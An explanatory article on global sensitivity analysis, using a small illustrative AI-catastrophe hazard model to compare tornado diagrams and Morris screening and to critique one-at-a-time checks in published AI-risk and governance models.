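# Global sensitivity analysis for finding the dominant parameters in AI catastrophe models

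## What is being ranked: a catastrophe model with a societal response

Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in a mathematical model's result comes from each uncertain input. Engineers, climate scientists and health economists rely on it. Government guidelines in Europe and the United States prescribe it for models that inform regulation, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues note in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019).

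Global sensitivity analysis is well suited to models that estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Such a model takes assumptions that nobody can yet measure, such as how quickly the danger grows or how well safety research works, and calculates the probability of an irreversible outcome, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. A range of assumptions yields a range of probabilities, which is often too wide to guide decisions. A range of 17 to 63 percent, for example, is compatible with very different policies. Before arguing over the range, it helps to know which assumptions make it so wide.

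Some of those assumptions concern how people will react. Governments and developers may slow AI development if danger becomes visible. A model will overstate the risk if it leaves out this response, and understate it if it assumes the response will be prompt and forceful. The features of the response also interact. For example, even a forceful response can prevent little if it arrives in the final year.

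### How a hazard adds up to a probability

Many catastrophe models start from a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. For example, a hazard of 10 percent a year in year eight means that a world with no catastrophe in the first seven years has a 10 percent chance of one in the eighth.

To get from a hazard to a probability, divide the period into short steps. In a step of length d, with hazard h, the chance of getting through is 1 − h × d. The chance of getting through every step is the product of all these terms. For small x, 1 − x is almost exactly exp(−x), so the product comes to exp(−H), where H is the sum of each hazard times its step length. As the steps shrink, H becomes the area under the hazard curve, known as the cumulative hazard. The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

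P = 1 − exp(−H)

Reliability engineers use the same relation for component lifetimes, and IEEE's reference page *Hazard Function* gives its general form. Two 2026 papers by the economist Li Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* and its companion *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, apply it to a monthly hazard of losing control over AI.

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a catastrophe probability P of 11.3 percent. P is only slightly below 12 percent because few worlds have a catastrophe during the year and so stop being at risk. The gap grows with larger hazards. A cumulative hazard of 1 gives a probability of 63 percent, and doubling the cumulative hazard to 2 raises the probability only to 86 percent.

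Because of this curve, taking 0.25 off a cumulative hazard of 2 lowers the probability by about 4 percentage points, while taking 0.25 off a cumulative hazard of 0.5 lowers it by about 17. The same restraint therefore looks more valuable when more of the other restraints are already in place, even if they are unrelated to it in the real world.

### The four parts of a response

The response function is the part of a model that sets how much society or developers restrain AI as danger appears. Four inputs are enough to describe a simple one: trigger, lag, strength and form.

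The trigger is the level of danger that starts the response. In a catastrophe model it can be the hazard itself, but in practice nobody can measure the hazard directly, so real triggers rely on something observable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that frontier laboratories have safety frameworks that bring in stricter protocols when an AI model shows a specific dangerous capability. The review argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. For labor policy, it recommends waiting for measurable effects on jobs and wages. The same technology can therefore trigger different responses at quite different dates.

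The lag is the time from when the trigger is reached to when the response begins. Part of it is the time news takes to travel. In the epidemic model of *The Tipping Effect of Delayed Interventions on the Evolution of COVID-19 Incidence*, society reacts to infections only after hearing of them. The rest is preparation time, which depends on the measure. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, holds that the US government could order a slowdown with little setup time. The group's preferred regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would take longer to prepare.

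Strength is the fraction by which the full response cuts the hazard. *SEIR+D epidemic modeling of infectious disease dynamics in Ebolowa*, a study of a town in Cameroon, models this very simply, multiplying the transmission rate by one minus a fixed fraction from the day the measures start.

People tend to express the effect of an AI policy as a change in probability, which has to be converted to a change in hazard. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the chance of AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under the risk cap. Inverting the formula shows that the cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51, a drop of 63 percent, while the probability falls by a little under half. A response strength taken directly from the two probabilities would therefore be too low.

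The remaining element is the form of the response, meaning its shape over time. In the Ebolowa model, the response arrives all at once. In *Containing a pandemic* (2020), the infection rate changes gradually after cases cross a threshold, because a society needs time to put restrictions into effect. Some proposals for AI are also gradual. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies start by using perhaps 5 percent of their computing power for published safety research, with the minimum rising to something like 25 percent once the arrangement works. Its proposed cap on monthly risk has another shape, since staying under a fixed cap requires a larger cut as the underlying hazard grows.

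### A model with sixteen results

A very small model is enough to demonstrate every method. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and they are round to keep the arithmetic short.

Before any response, the hazard is 0.02t per year, where t is the number of years since the start. It rises from zero to 2 percent per year at year one and 20 percent per year at year ten, when the model stops. The cumulative hazard, which is the area under this line, is 0.01t² by year t. It reaches 1 at year ten, so the probability of catastrophe with no response is 63 percent.

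Each of the four response inputs can take two values:

| Input | One value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | hazard of 4% a year (reached in year 2) | hazard of 12% a year (reached in year 6) |
| Lag | 1 year | 3 years |
| Strength | 30% (weak) | 90% (strong) |
| Form | immediate | rises evenly over 4 years (gradual) |

Each of the four inputs has two equally likely values, and the inputs are independent, so learning one input's value gives no information about the others. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, each with a probability of one in sixteen.

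In the run with the low trigger, the short lag, the strong response and the immediate form, the hazard reaches 4 percent in year 2, and the response begins one year later. By year 3, the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Without a response, the remaining seven years would add 0.91. The response cuts that by 90 percent, to 0.091. The total is therefore 0.181, and P = 1 − exp(−0.181) = 16.6 percent.

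In the gradual form, the same response also begins in year 3 but reaches full strength only in year 7. In year 5 it is at half strength and cuts the hazard by 45 percent, from 10 percent a year to 5.5 percent. Over the four years of build-up, it removes 0.204 of cumulative hazard, whereas an immediate response would have removed 0.36. From year 7 onward the two forms are identical, and each removes 0.459. The cumulative hazard is therefore 1 − 0.204 − 0.459 = 0.337, and the probability of catastrophe is 28.6 percent.

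The same steps give all sixteen results. The table shows the probability of catastrophe within ten years, in percent:

| Trigger | Lag | Response starts | Strong, immediate | Strong, gradual | Weak, immediate | Weak, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 year | year 3 | 16.6 | 28.6 | 51.7 | 54.1 |
| 4% | 3 years | year 5 | 27.7 | 42.5 | 53.9 | 57.3 |
| 12% | 1 year | year 7 | 41.8 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
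| 12% | 3 years | year 9 | 56.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 62.9 |

Trigger and lag affect the result only through the year in which the response starts. The effect of the start year varies by column. Moving it from year 3 to year 9 adds about 40 percentage points to the risk when the response is strong and immediate, and about 9 when it is weak and immediate. The effect of strength also depends on the start year. For an immediate response, a strong one lowers the risk by 35 points more than a weak one if it starts in year 3, and by fewer than 5 if it starts in year 9. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and most of the difficulty in ranking the inputs comes from these interactions.

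The form of the response matters. A strong response that builds up over four years does about as well as an immediate one that starts two years later (28.6 against 27.7 percent, 42.5 against 41.8, 55.9 against 56.4). In the bottom row, a strong gradual response does slightly worse than a weak immediate one, because the ten years end when it has reached only a quarter of its full strength.

The model makes two important simplifications. First, the response never ends once it begins. In the run worked above, it cuts the hazard in year 3 from 6 percent a year to 0.6 percent, far below the level that triggered it. A society watching only the current hazard might conclude that the danger had passed. *Containing a pandemic* allows for this with a second threshold, below which the restrictions lift, but the sixteen runs have no such threshold.

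The other simplification is that the model assumes a slow timescale. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the dangerous period lasts a year and a half at full speed, so a one-year lag would take up two thirds of it.

### How wide the spread is, and what causes it

Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the sixteen results are spread, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that spread. *Sensitivity analysis of models*, a page from the European Commission's modelling center, makes the same distinction and recommends doing both together.

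In the example's uncertainty analysis, the sixteen results range from 16.6 to 62.9 percent, with a mean of 49.4 percent. Eleven are above 50 percent, and the five below it all come from strong responses.

The variance measures the spread of the results as the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is about 185 squared percentage points, which gives a standard deviation (its square root) of 13.6 percentage points. Because the distances are squared, the results farthest from the mean contribute the most. The lowest run, at 16.6 percent, is 33 points below the mean and accounts for more than a third of the total variance. Explaining the variance in this model therefore largely means explaining why a few runs turn out much safer than the rest.

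None of these figures ranks the inputs yet. Saltelli and colleagues found that modelers often carry out an uncertainty analysis and call it a sensitivity analysis. In economics and finance, "sensitivity analysis" commonly means checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. A paper on AI risk can therefore have a section headed "sensitivity analysis" that reports a low case and a high case without showing which input accounts for the difference.

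A ranking also covers only the inputs that the analyst chose to vary. In the example, the growth of the hazard is fixed at 0.02 per year, so no method will identify it as important, even though doubling it would raise the probability of catastrophe without a response from 63 to 86 percent. Some uncertainties cannot be quantified. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025), its handbook for officials who assess new laws, limits sensitivity analysis to those that can, and warns that insisting on quantification creates false confidence.

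*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) separates local methods, which describe the model's behavior around one chosen point, from global methods, which cover the whole range of every input that varies. A global method generally needs a probability for each input value. The sixteen-run model treats the values as equally likely and independent, which is as much an assumption as the 0.02.

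Published work often uses three tools. A tornado diagram is a bar chart with the longest bar on top. Each bar shows how far the output moves when one input goes from a low to a high value while the others stay at a base case. *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from the York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC), describes it as a standard display in health economics. A screening method uses few model runs, changing each input from several starting points, to separate the inputs that matter from those an analyst can ignore. A variance share is the fraction of the output's variance that an analyst would expect to eliminate by learning an input's true value.

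In a European Commission example of the last kind, the stock of flammable material accounts for 38 percent of the variance in a cost, and a group of engineering variables accounts for another 15 percent. Calculating such figures can take many thousands of runs for a large model, but a reader can work them out for the sixteen-run model from the table with a pocket calculator.

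## One-at-a-time analysis and tornado diagrams

A one-at-a-time analysis starts from a base case, which sets every input to a single value, usually the best guess. The analyst runs the model on the base case, then changes one input at a time, running the model at that input's low value and at its high value while keeping the others at their base values. In a tornado diagram, each input has a bar that runs from its lowest result to its highest. Sorting the bars by length produces the funnel shape that gives the diagram its name.

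One-at-a-time analysis needs few model runs. For ten inputs, each with a low, base and high value, it takes 21 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 59,049.

### Two tornados from one model

In the sixteen-run model, each input has only two values, and the base case uses one of them. Each bar therefore needs only one run besides the base case. The full tornado diagram needs five runs, including the base case, and all five are already in the table of results.

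Suppose one analyst expects society to react early but weakly. This analyst's base case, the early base, has the 4 percent trigger, the one-year lag, the weak response and the immediate form, and its probability of catastrophe is 51.7 percent. Another analyst expects a strong but late reaction. The late base has the 12 percent trigger, the three-year lag, the strong response and the gradual form, and its probability is 62.4 percent. Both analysts use the same equations and the same input values.

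| Input changed | Result from early base (51.7%) | Bar length (points) | Result from late base (62.4%) | Bar length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 16.6% | 35.1 | 62.9% | 0.5 |
| Trigger | 57.1% | 5.5 | 42.5% | 19.9 |
| Form | 54.1% | 2.4 | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| Lag | 53.9% | 2.3 | 55.9% | 6.5 |

(The bar lengths come from unrounded results, so some differ by 0.1 from what the rounded percentages give.)

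From the early base, the bar for strength is more than six times as long as any other, which would suggest studying how hard governments are likely to clamp down and not worrying much about when. From the late base, the trigger has the longest bar and strength has the shortest, at half a point, so the advice would be to focus on when governments clamp down instead of how hard.

### Why strength falls from first to last

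Strength is the share of the remaining hazard that the response removes. In the early base, the response begins in year 3, when 0.91 of the cumulative hazard of 1 is still ahead. A weak response removes 30 percent of that, or 0.273, and a strong one removes 90 percent, or 0.819. This large difference gives strength a long bar in the tornado diagram.

In the late base, the response begins in year 9, when only 0.19 of the cumulative hazard remains. It builds up over four years, so it reaches only a quarter of its full strength before the model stops. A strong response removes 0.022 and a weak one 0.007. Going from weak to strong triples the hazard removed in both bases, but in the late base this is an increase of only about 0.015.

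The trigger's bar changes for a related reason. In the early base, the higher trigger delays the response from year 3 to year 7. Those four years contain 0.40 of cumulative hazard, of which a weak response would have stopped only 0.12. In the late base, the lower trigger brings a strong response forward from year 9 to year 5, which raises the hazard removed from 0.022 to 0.447. The effect of timing depends on the strength of the response, and this dependence appears as an interaction in a variance calculation.

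With one extra run that changed all four inputs together, either analyst could have seen that the effects in their tornado don't add up. The two bases differ in all four inputs, so if the effects in the early tornado were additive, their sum would predict the result at the late base. Starting from 51.7 percent, the stronger response subtracts 35.1 points and the other three changes add 5.5, 2.4 and 2.3. That predicts about 27 percent for the late base, but the model gives 62.4 percent.

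Anyone with a tornado diagram and access to the model can repeat this check by making all the input changes at once and comparing the result with the base result plus the sum of the changes in output from each input alone. A wide gap proves that the inputs interact, but a close match is weaker evidence that they don't, since interactions can cancel.

The top-ranked parameter also varies across the full set of sixteen possible bases. The trigger ranks first for ten of them, strength for six, and lag and form for none. The trigger ranks first for seven of the eight bases with a strong response, while strength ranks first for five of the eight with a weak response. Strength ranks last for four of the sixteen.

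So strength matters most in this model only if, roughly, the response would otherwise be weak and would not come too late. Even when the base case is the best guess, the ranking still depends on that guess, which people often disagree about in AI forecasting.

The choice of base also limits the range that a tornado diagram shows. The five runs around the late base give results between 42.5 and 62.9 percent. Four of the sixteen results fall below this range. The lowest, 16.6 percent, requires changing three inputs from the late base, so changing one input at a time from that base never reaches it.

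### The sphere inside the cube

Saltelli and Annoni explained this limitation geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If three inputs are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, every possible combination is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the base case is at the center. Changing one input to its low or high value moves the point half a unit, to the middle of a face. The six points reached this way lie on a sphere that just touches the faces and fills π/6, or 52 percent, of the cube. The corners, where several inputs are extreme together, are outside the sphere.

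With more inputs the sphere shrinks relative to the cube. For an even number of inputs k, its share of the volume is

π^(k/2) / (2^k × (k/2)!)

This comes to 31 percent for four inputs and 0.25 percent for ten. The faces are always half a unit from the center, but the corners get farther away as inputs are added, from 0.87 units with three inputs to 1.58 with ten. With ten inputs, nearly all the possible combinations are in regions that a one-at-a-time analysis cannot reach.

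Saltelli and colleagues point out that even the 0.25 percent figure overstates the coverage, because the runs lie only on straight lines through the sphere's center.

A global analysis can place runs in the other 99.75 percent of the volume, which a one-at-a-time analysis cannot do however many runs it uses. It does not literally cover that region, because a thousand randomly placed runs also fill no volume. The geometry alone does not prove that anything interesting happens near the corners, because that depends on the model. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article on a research news site of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only under a particular combination of conditions. Moving one condition at a time from a safe starting point would never reveal the explosion.

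When each input has only two values, as in the sixteen-run model, the base case is itself a corner of the input space, and we measure coverage by counting combinations instead of by volume. A tornado diagram uses 5 of the 16 combinations. With ten two-valued inputs, it would use 11 of 1,024.

### What modelers do, and why

Most modelers seem to have kept using one-at-a-time analysis anyway. UABDivulga reports that about 96% of sensitivity analyses in 2014 failed to vary the inputs in combination, and refers to a review by Ferretti, Saltelli and Tarantola. Saltelli and colleagues later reviewed highly cited papers across many disciplines. They classified an analysis as one-at-a-time if it changed one input at a time from a single starting point, whatever the size of the step, and as global if it changed inputs together or repeated single steps from many starting points. Many of the papers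 failed to explore the input combinations properly, and the results differed widely between fields.

These reviews count how often studies used each procedure. They do not show how many of the resulting rankings were wrong, and a one-at-a-time ranking works well for some models.

Saltelli and colleagues also list reasons why modelers still vary one input at a time. Modelers learn to think in derivatives, which measure the effect of one variable with the others fixed. They trust their baseline and dislike straying far from it. If only one input has changed, it must have caused any change in the output. Changing several inputs at once makes the model more likely to crash. The last reason, which Saltelli and colleagues take from the econometrician Edward Leamer, is that an honest treatment of all the uncertainty can produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

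Some of the reasons for using a tornado diagram are decent. It needs few model runs, which matters when one run of a large model takes hours. It is also easy to read. Readers need no statistics to understand "A shorter lag lowers the risk by 6.5 points", as long as the base case is stated next to it.

One-at-a-time runs also help catch mistakes. In both tornados above, a higher trigger, a longer lag, a weaker response and a slower build-up all raise the risk, as they should. A bar pointing the wrong way would suggest a coding error and show the analyst which input to check. Saltelli and colleagues prefer global analysis for this purpose because it runs the model on untried combinations of inputs and so rarely fails to find a bug. Although a global run is more likely to trigger a bug, a one-at-a-time run makes it easier to trace.

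One-at-a-time analysis works best when the model's output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one input. Moving one input then changes only one term, and the others cancel when the analyst subtracts the base result, so the bar has the same length whatever the base case. UABDivulga gives a stricter condition, that the model be linear. Additive effects can be curved without distorting the bars, unless the output peaks or dips between an input's low and high values, because the two end points then miss the peak or dip.

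Catastrophe models that include a societal response rarely meet the condition that parameters don't interact. The response multiplies a hazard, so its effect depends on how much hazard there is. The curved relation between cumulative hazard and probability also makes even unrelated safeguards interact.

### One-at-a-time checks in AI models

An early example of ranking the inputs to a model of AI progress is the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* by Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report models AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to able to do nearly everything people can. It focuses on one output, the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Davidson notes that a faster takeoff leaves less time to act after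 the first clear evidence of danger, so this output bears directly on the response, though it is not a probability of catastrophe.

The research group Epoch AI coded the model and built a website for it, which included a report on the importance of each parameter. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI's announcement of the site, calls this report "a superficial sensitivity analysis" and gives more prominence to a summary of 10,000 runs with randomly sampled parameter values. A companion set of runs changes only one assumption, replacing the range of values for the computing power needed to automate all productive tasks with a more aggressive range.

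Plotting each parameter against the results of those 10,000 runs would count as a global analysis under Saltelli and colleagues' definition. It would take little extra computation, since the runs were already done.

#### How long an agreement lasts

Gan's 2026 papers contain more informative checks, because they give numbers and sometimes vary two inputs together. *Agreements Have a Clock* concerns two rival countries that agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a country would need to catch up with the frozen leader by secretly resuming work falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. As the time to react shrinks, deterring a cheat takes more intensive monitoring. In the base case, monitoring begins to cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries at month 18.9.

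Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The effects are asymmetric because cooperation is worthwhile only if a would-be cheat would need more than a minimum time to catch up, and that minimum is proportional to the monitoring cost. It is 3.45 months at half the base cost, 6.89 at the base cost and 13.79 at double. The last figure exceeds the 12 months that catching up would take on day one.

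A tornado diagram would misrepresent this input at both ends. "Never" can't be plotted on an axis of months. Month 31.8 is when the rest of the pause becomes too short for a cheat to catch up before development restarts anyway, so Gan's model stops applying there, and the month doesn't mark a breakdown in cooperation. A bar drawn between the two would have an arbitrary length, though it would look precise.

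Gan varies the monitoring cost together with a second input, the delay before a country can restart its own program after detecting cheating. This delay resembles the lag in a response function. A two-month delay ends the agreement 8.0 months sooner at the base cost and 6.4 months sooner at half the cost. At double the cost, the delay has no effect because there is no agreement.

In a separate table, Gan varies five inputs one at a time. The growth of computing power and the monitoring cost have the largest effect on when the agreement ends. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement ends at month 10.9. Doubling the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months only moves the end from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

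That last result also depends on the base case. Gan considers another agreement, which commits both countries to equal safety research, and finds that it lasts until month 25.5. Doubling the takeoff period moves that date to month 31.7, the end of the model's range, or to month 27.8 if the planned pause doubles too. The takeoff period therefore shifts the date by at least 2.3 months under this agreement, compared with 0.2 months under the previous one.

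#### Ten versions of safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares a base scenario with nine alternatives that each change one assumption about how safety research works, such as how much a month of research achieves, how much of the knowledge still applies to stronger models, or whether danger continues after the takeoff period. For each scenario, Gan calculates how much six rules lower a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Five of the rules slow AI development, and Gan first adjusts these so that each uses a year of delay.

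Four of the rules lower the probability in every version. Fixed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and customers lower it by 15 to 71 points, a pause devoted to safety research by 21 to 68, moving computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development by 7 to 44, and a pause that gives all computing power to customers by 6 to 17. The effect of a ceiling on monthly risk ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall, and that of making researchers use older AI models from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. The bars for these last two rules cross zero, which matters more than their length.

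Because each alternative changes one assumption, the table cannot reveal what happens when two change together. Gan does try one such pair elsewhere in the paper, when asking at what point in the takeoff period a 12-month safety pause should begin:

| Assumption changed | Best month to start the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Research becomes three times as productive as AI advances | 0 |
| Half of the knowledge carries over to the strongest models | 2.1 |
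| Both | 9.2 |

Someone who tested the changes only separately would conclude that the pause should start at or near the beginning. When both changes are made together, waiting until month 9.2 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. The interaction moves the best date a lot but changes the risk by about three points.

The same paper shows that "with everything else held fixed" is ambiguous. Suppose safety research is half as productive as in the base scenario. If the underlying danger of each AI model stays fixed, the probability of catastrophe without any slowdown rises from 75 to 93.5 percent, and the risk ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. If Gan instead keeps the 75 percent fixed and adjusts the underlying danger to match, the same ceiling raises the probability to 81.6 percent. Because the same change to the same input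 can make the ceiling either reduce or increase the risk, a one-at-a-time result is incomplete unless the analyst states what was held fixed.

#### Moving the inputs together

Some analysts go to the opposite extreme and move everything at once. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models the ability of human institutions to challenge decisions made by AI. This capacity shrinks each year at one rate because institutions delegate decisions and at another because people stop using their skills. Below some threshold, rebuilding it is no longer feasible. The sensitivity analysis consists of three scenarios:

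| Scenario | Loss from delegation (per year) | Loss from disuse (per year) | Threshold reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3% | 2% | 40–50 years |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 years |
| Aggressive | 15% | 15% | 8–12 years |

The three scenarios change both rates together, so the table gives a range of dates but doesn't show how much each rate contributes to it or whether the two interact. A rough calculation from Sahoo's equation can separate their effects. If institutions delegate every decision and human skills go entirely unused, the yearly loss is the sum of the two rates, 17 percent in the baseline. Cutting only the delegation rate to its conservative value makes the decline take about 1.5 times as long. Cutting only the disuse rate makes it take 1.8 times as long, and cutting both, 3.6 times. The calculation is crude, since the published dates imply a ratio nearer 2.6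 for the last case, but it suggests that disuse matters somewhat more than delegation when the rates are lowered, and that the two rates interact.

Sahoo concludes that only the timeline is uncertain, not the endpoint, because all three scenarios reach the threshold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the equation for human capacity has terms that reduce it but none that restore it. No values of the two rates could have produced a recovery.

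## Morris screening: finding the inputs that can be ignored

A tornado diagram shows each input's effect from only one base case. Morris screening changes one input at a time from many random starting points and averages each input's effects. Inputs that have little effect from any starting point can stay fixed at any plausible value, while computing time and research go to the others.

The statistician Max Morris introduced the method in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). It doesn't assume that only a few inputs matter, or that raising an input always moves the output in the same direction.

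### A path that changes each input once

The analyst rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and allows it p evenly spaced values, or levels. Four levels, for example, are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The procedure is then:

1. Pick a random point on this grid and run the model there.
2. Pick an input at random, move it up or down by a fixed step δ, and run the model again.
3. From the new point, move another input, and carry on until every input has moved once.
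4. Start again from a new random point, in a new random order, until there are r such paths.

Each move gives one elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by the change in the input:

EE = (output after the move − output before it) / (change in the input, +δ or −δ)

In the sixteen-run model each input has two levels, so δ is 1 and an elementary effect is simply the difference between two entries in the table of results. One possible path is:

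| Move | Probability of catastrophe | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 12% trigger, 1-year lag, strong, immediate | 41.8% | |
| Trigger down to 4% | 16.6% | −25.2 |
| Strength down to weak | 51.7% | +35.1 |
| Form to gradual | 54.1% | +2.4 |
| Lag up to 3 years | 57.3% | +3.2 |

Lowering the trigger lowered the risk, so the trigger's elementary effect is positive (+25.2). Lowering strength raised the risk, so strength's elementary effect is negative (−35.1).

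A single path is no more reliable than a tornado diagram, so the method relies on averaging over many paths. Form and lag look unimportant on this path because they changed after the response had become weak. If strength had changed last, form and lag would have had effects of about 12 and 14 points, and strength only about 15.

### Why the plain average can fail

Morris summarized each input's r elementary effects by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ:

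μ = (1/r) × Σ EE

σ = √[ Σ (EE − μ)² / (r − 1) ]

The mean, μ, is misleading when effects change sign, as the effect of Gan's risk ceiling did. If an input adds 20 points in half of the moves and subtracts 20 in the other half, μ is zero, and the analyst might discard the input even though it changes the result by 20 points every time.

Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, fixed this by averaging the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs:

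μ* = (1/r) × Σ |EE|

In the example, μ* is 20. In their paper's twelve-input test function, μ is close to zero for most inputs, including some important ones, because positive and negative effects cancel. μ* doesn't show the direction of an input's effect, but the analyst can get it from μ without more model runs. If μ* equals the absolute value of μ, every effect has the same sign.

### The result for the sixteen-run model

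Each input has exactly eight elementary effects in this model, one for each combination of the other three. All of them come from the table of results, so there is no need to sample paths. The sizes, in percentage points and in ascending order, are:

| Input | Eight elementary effects | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.5, 4.7, 5.1, 14.8, 15.3, 25.5, 26.2, 35.1 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Trigger | 5.5, 5.6, 6.8, 7.1, 19.9, 25.2, 27.2, 28.6 | 15.8 | 10.5 |
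| Form | 1.9, 2.4, 3.4, 3.8, 6.1, 12.1, 14.1, 14.7 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Lag | 2.0, 2.3, 3.2, 3.9, 6.5, 11.2, 13.9, 14.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Strength and trigger have nearly equal overall effects, a little over twice those of form and lag. No input has a small enough effect to drop. Strength's eight individual effects range from the size of its bar in the late-base tornado diagram to the size of its bar in the early-base one.

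Analysts usually plot these results with μ* on the horizontal axis, σ on the vertical axis and one point for each input. An input near the origin has little effect anywhere in the input space. An input far to the right and low down has a large effect that is much the same throughout the space. An input high on the plot has an effect that varies a lot across the space.

Garcia Sanchez, Lacarrière and colleagues (2012), in *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations*, suggest judging whether σ is high by dividing it by μ*. A ratio below 0.1 indicates an almost linear effect, and a ratio below 0.5 indicates an effect that nearly always has the same sign. In the sixteen-run model, the four ratios range from 0.66 to 0.77, even though each input's effects all have the same sign. The thresholds are based on the assumption that the effects follow a bell curve, which these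 don't. For instance, the trigger's effects fall into two clusters, from 5.5 to 7.1 points when the response is weak and from 19.9 to 28.6 when it is strong.

### What a large σ leaves open

An input's elementary effect can vary because the input's own influence is curved or because the effect depends on another input. In the two models below, x has four levels from 0 to 1 and moves in steps of 2/3. In the first, the output is x². Moving x from 0 to 2/3 gives an elementary effect of 2/3, and moving it from 1/3 to 1 gives 4/3. In the second, the output is x × (2/3 + 2/3 × z), where z is another input that is either 0 or 1. The effect of x is then 2/3 when z is 0 and 4/3 when z is 1. The μ, μ* and σ of x are the same in both models, but only the second has an interaction.

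In the sixteen-run model, all of σ must come from interactions, because two levels are too few to reveal a curve. With more levels, σ can also come from curvature, and the analyst needs further evidence to tell the two apart. *One-at-a-Time Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (Sun, Santner and Dean, 2013) plots each elementary effect against the starting values of the inputs. In its example, the effects of a curved input vary with that input's own starting value, while the effects of an interacting input vary with the starting value of the input it interacts with.

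The additivity check from the tornado diagrams also works on a single pair of inputs. Starting from the safest of the sixteen runs, at 16.6 percent, weakening the response adds 35.1 points and raising the trigger adds 25.2. If the two effects were additive, making both changes would give 76.9 percent. It gives 57.1 percent, so the interaction lowers the total by almost 20 points. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues estimate that doing this systematically takes about k² × r runs. They cut their list from 24 inputs to 12 before trying it.

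### Runs, levels and steps

A path through k inputs takes k + 1 runs, so r paths take r(k + 1). Ten paths through the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model with 33 parameters, would take 340 runs, compared with 660 if every effect used a separate pair of runs. According to Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, calculating variance shares for a model with only 12 inputs takes at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as a Morris screening. Morris screening doesn't save runs for very small models. Ten paths through the four inputs of the example would take 50 runs, although only sixteen different runs are possible.

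Morris recommended an even number of levels, p, and a step of p / [2(p − 1)]. With four levels the step is 2/3, so moves connect 0 with 2/3 and 1/3 with 1, and the paths visit every level equally often. A step of 1/3 would visit the middle levels more often. Rutjens, Band and colleagues (2023) explain in *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range* that yes-or-no inputs need two levels and a step of 1.

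Rutjens and colleagues also warn against calculating effects in the inputs' original units. In the sixteen-run model, the lag has a μ* of 3.6 points per year of lag, or 0.3 points per month, and neither figure can be compared with an effect per percentage point of strength. Multiplying each effect by the width of its input's range makes the effects comparable, but the ranking then depends on the ranges, so a carelessly chosen range can make an input look important or negligible.

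Rutjens and colleagues found that methods with smaller, varying steps usually ranked inputs as well as or better than methods with large fixed steps. Sun and colleagues point out that a fixed step can also miss a repeating pattern in the output if the step size matches the pattern's period.

According to mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a software guide to the method, Morris used three or four paths in his examples, and later work mentions 10 to 50. The guide recommends at least ten when there are more than about ten inputs. Four can be enough to sort inputs roughly. Sun and colleagues found that four paths always separated the ten active inputs from the ten inactive ones on a 20-input test function that Morris devised. But on a similar six-input function, the average effects varied considerably among 5,000 sets of four paths. In the sixteen-run model, ten random paths would give strength's μ*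 a standard error of nearly 4 points. That would usually be enough to rank strength above lag, but its order relative to the trigger would be close to chance.

Researchers disagree about whether to select paths for spread. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 random paths and keep the set that is most spread out, which they say is always better than choosing at random. Rutjens and colleagues later tested how well different designs estimated variance shares and found that the designs with the most spread tended to have the largest errors.

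### Screening inputs in groups

When even r(k + 1) runs are too many, an analyst can move several inputs together as a group. With ten paths, 33 inputs in six groups need only 70 runs. Grouping requires μ* instead of μ because some inputs in a group may increase while others decrease, so the sign of the effect has no meaning.

You can't tell from a group's μ* which members matter, and it isn't the sum of theirs. In the sixteen-run model, grouping trigger and lag gives a μ* of 15.8, the same as the trigger alone, even though lag's own μ* is 7.2. The response starts six years later when both rise, but its start shifts by only two years when one rises and the other falls, and the large and small effects average to the trigger's own.

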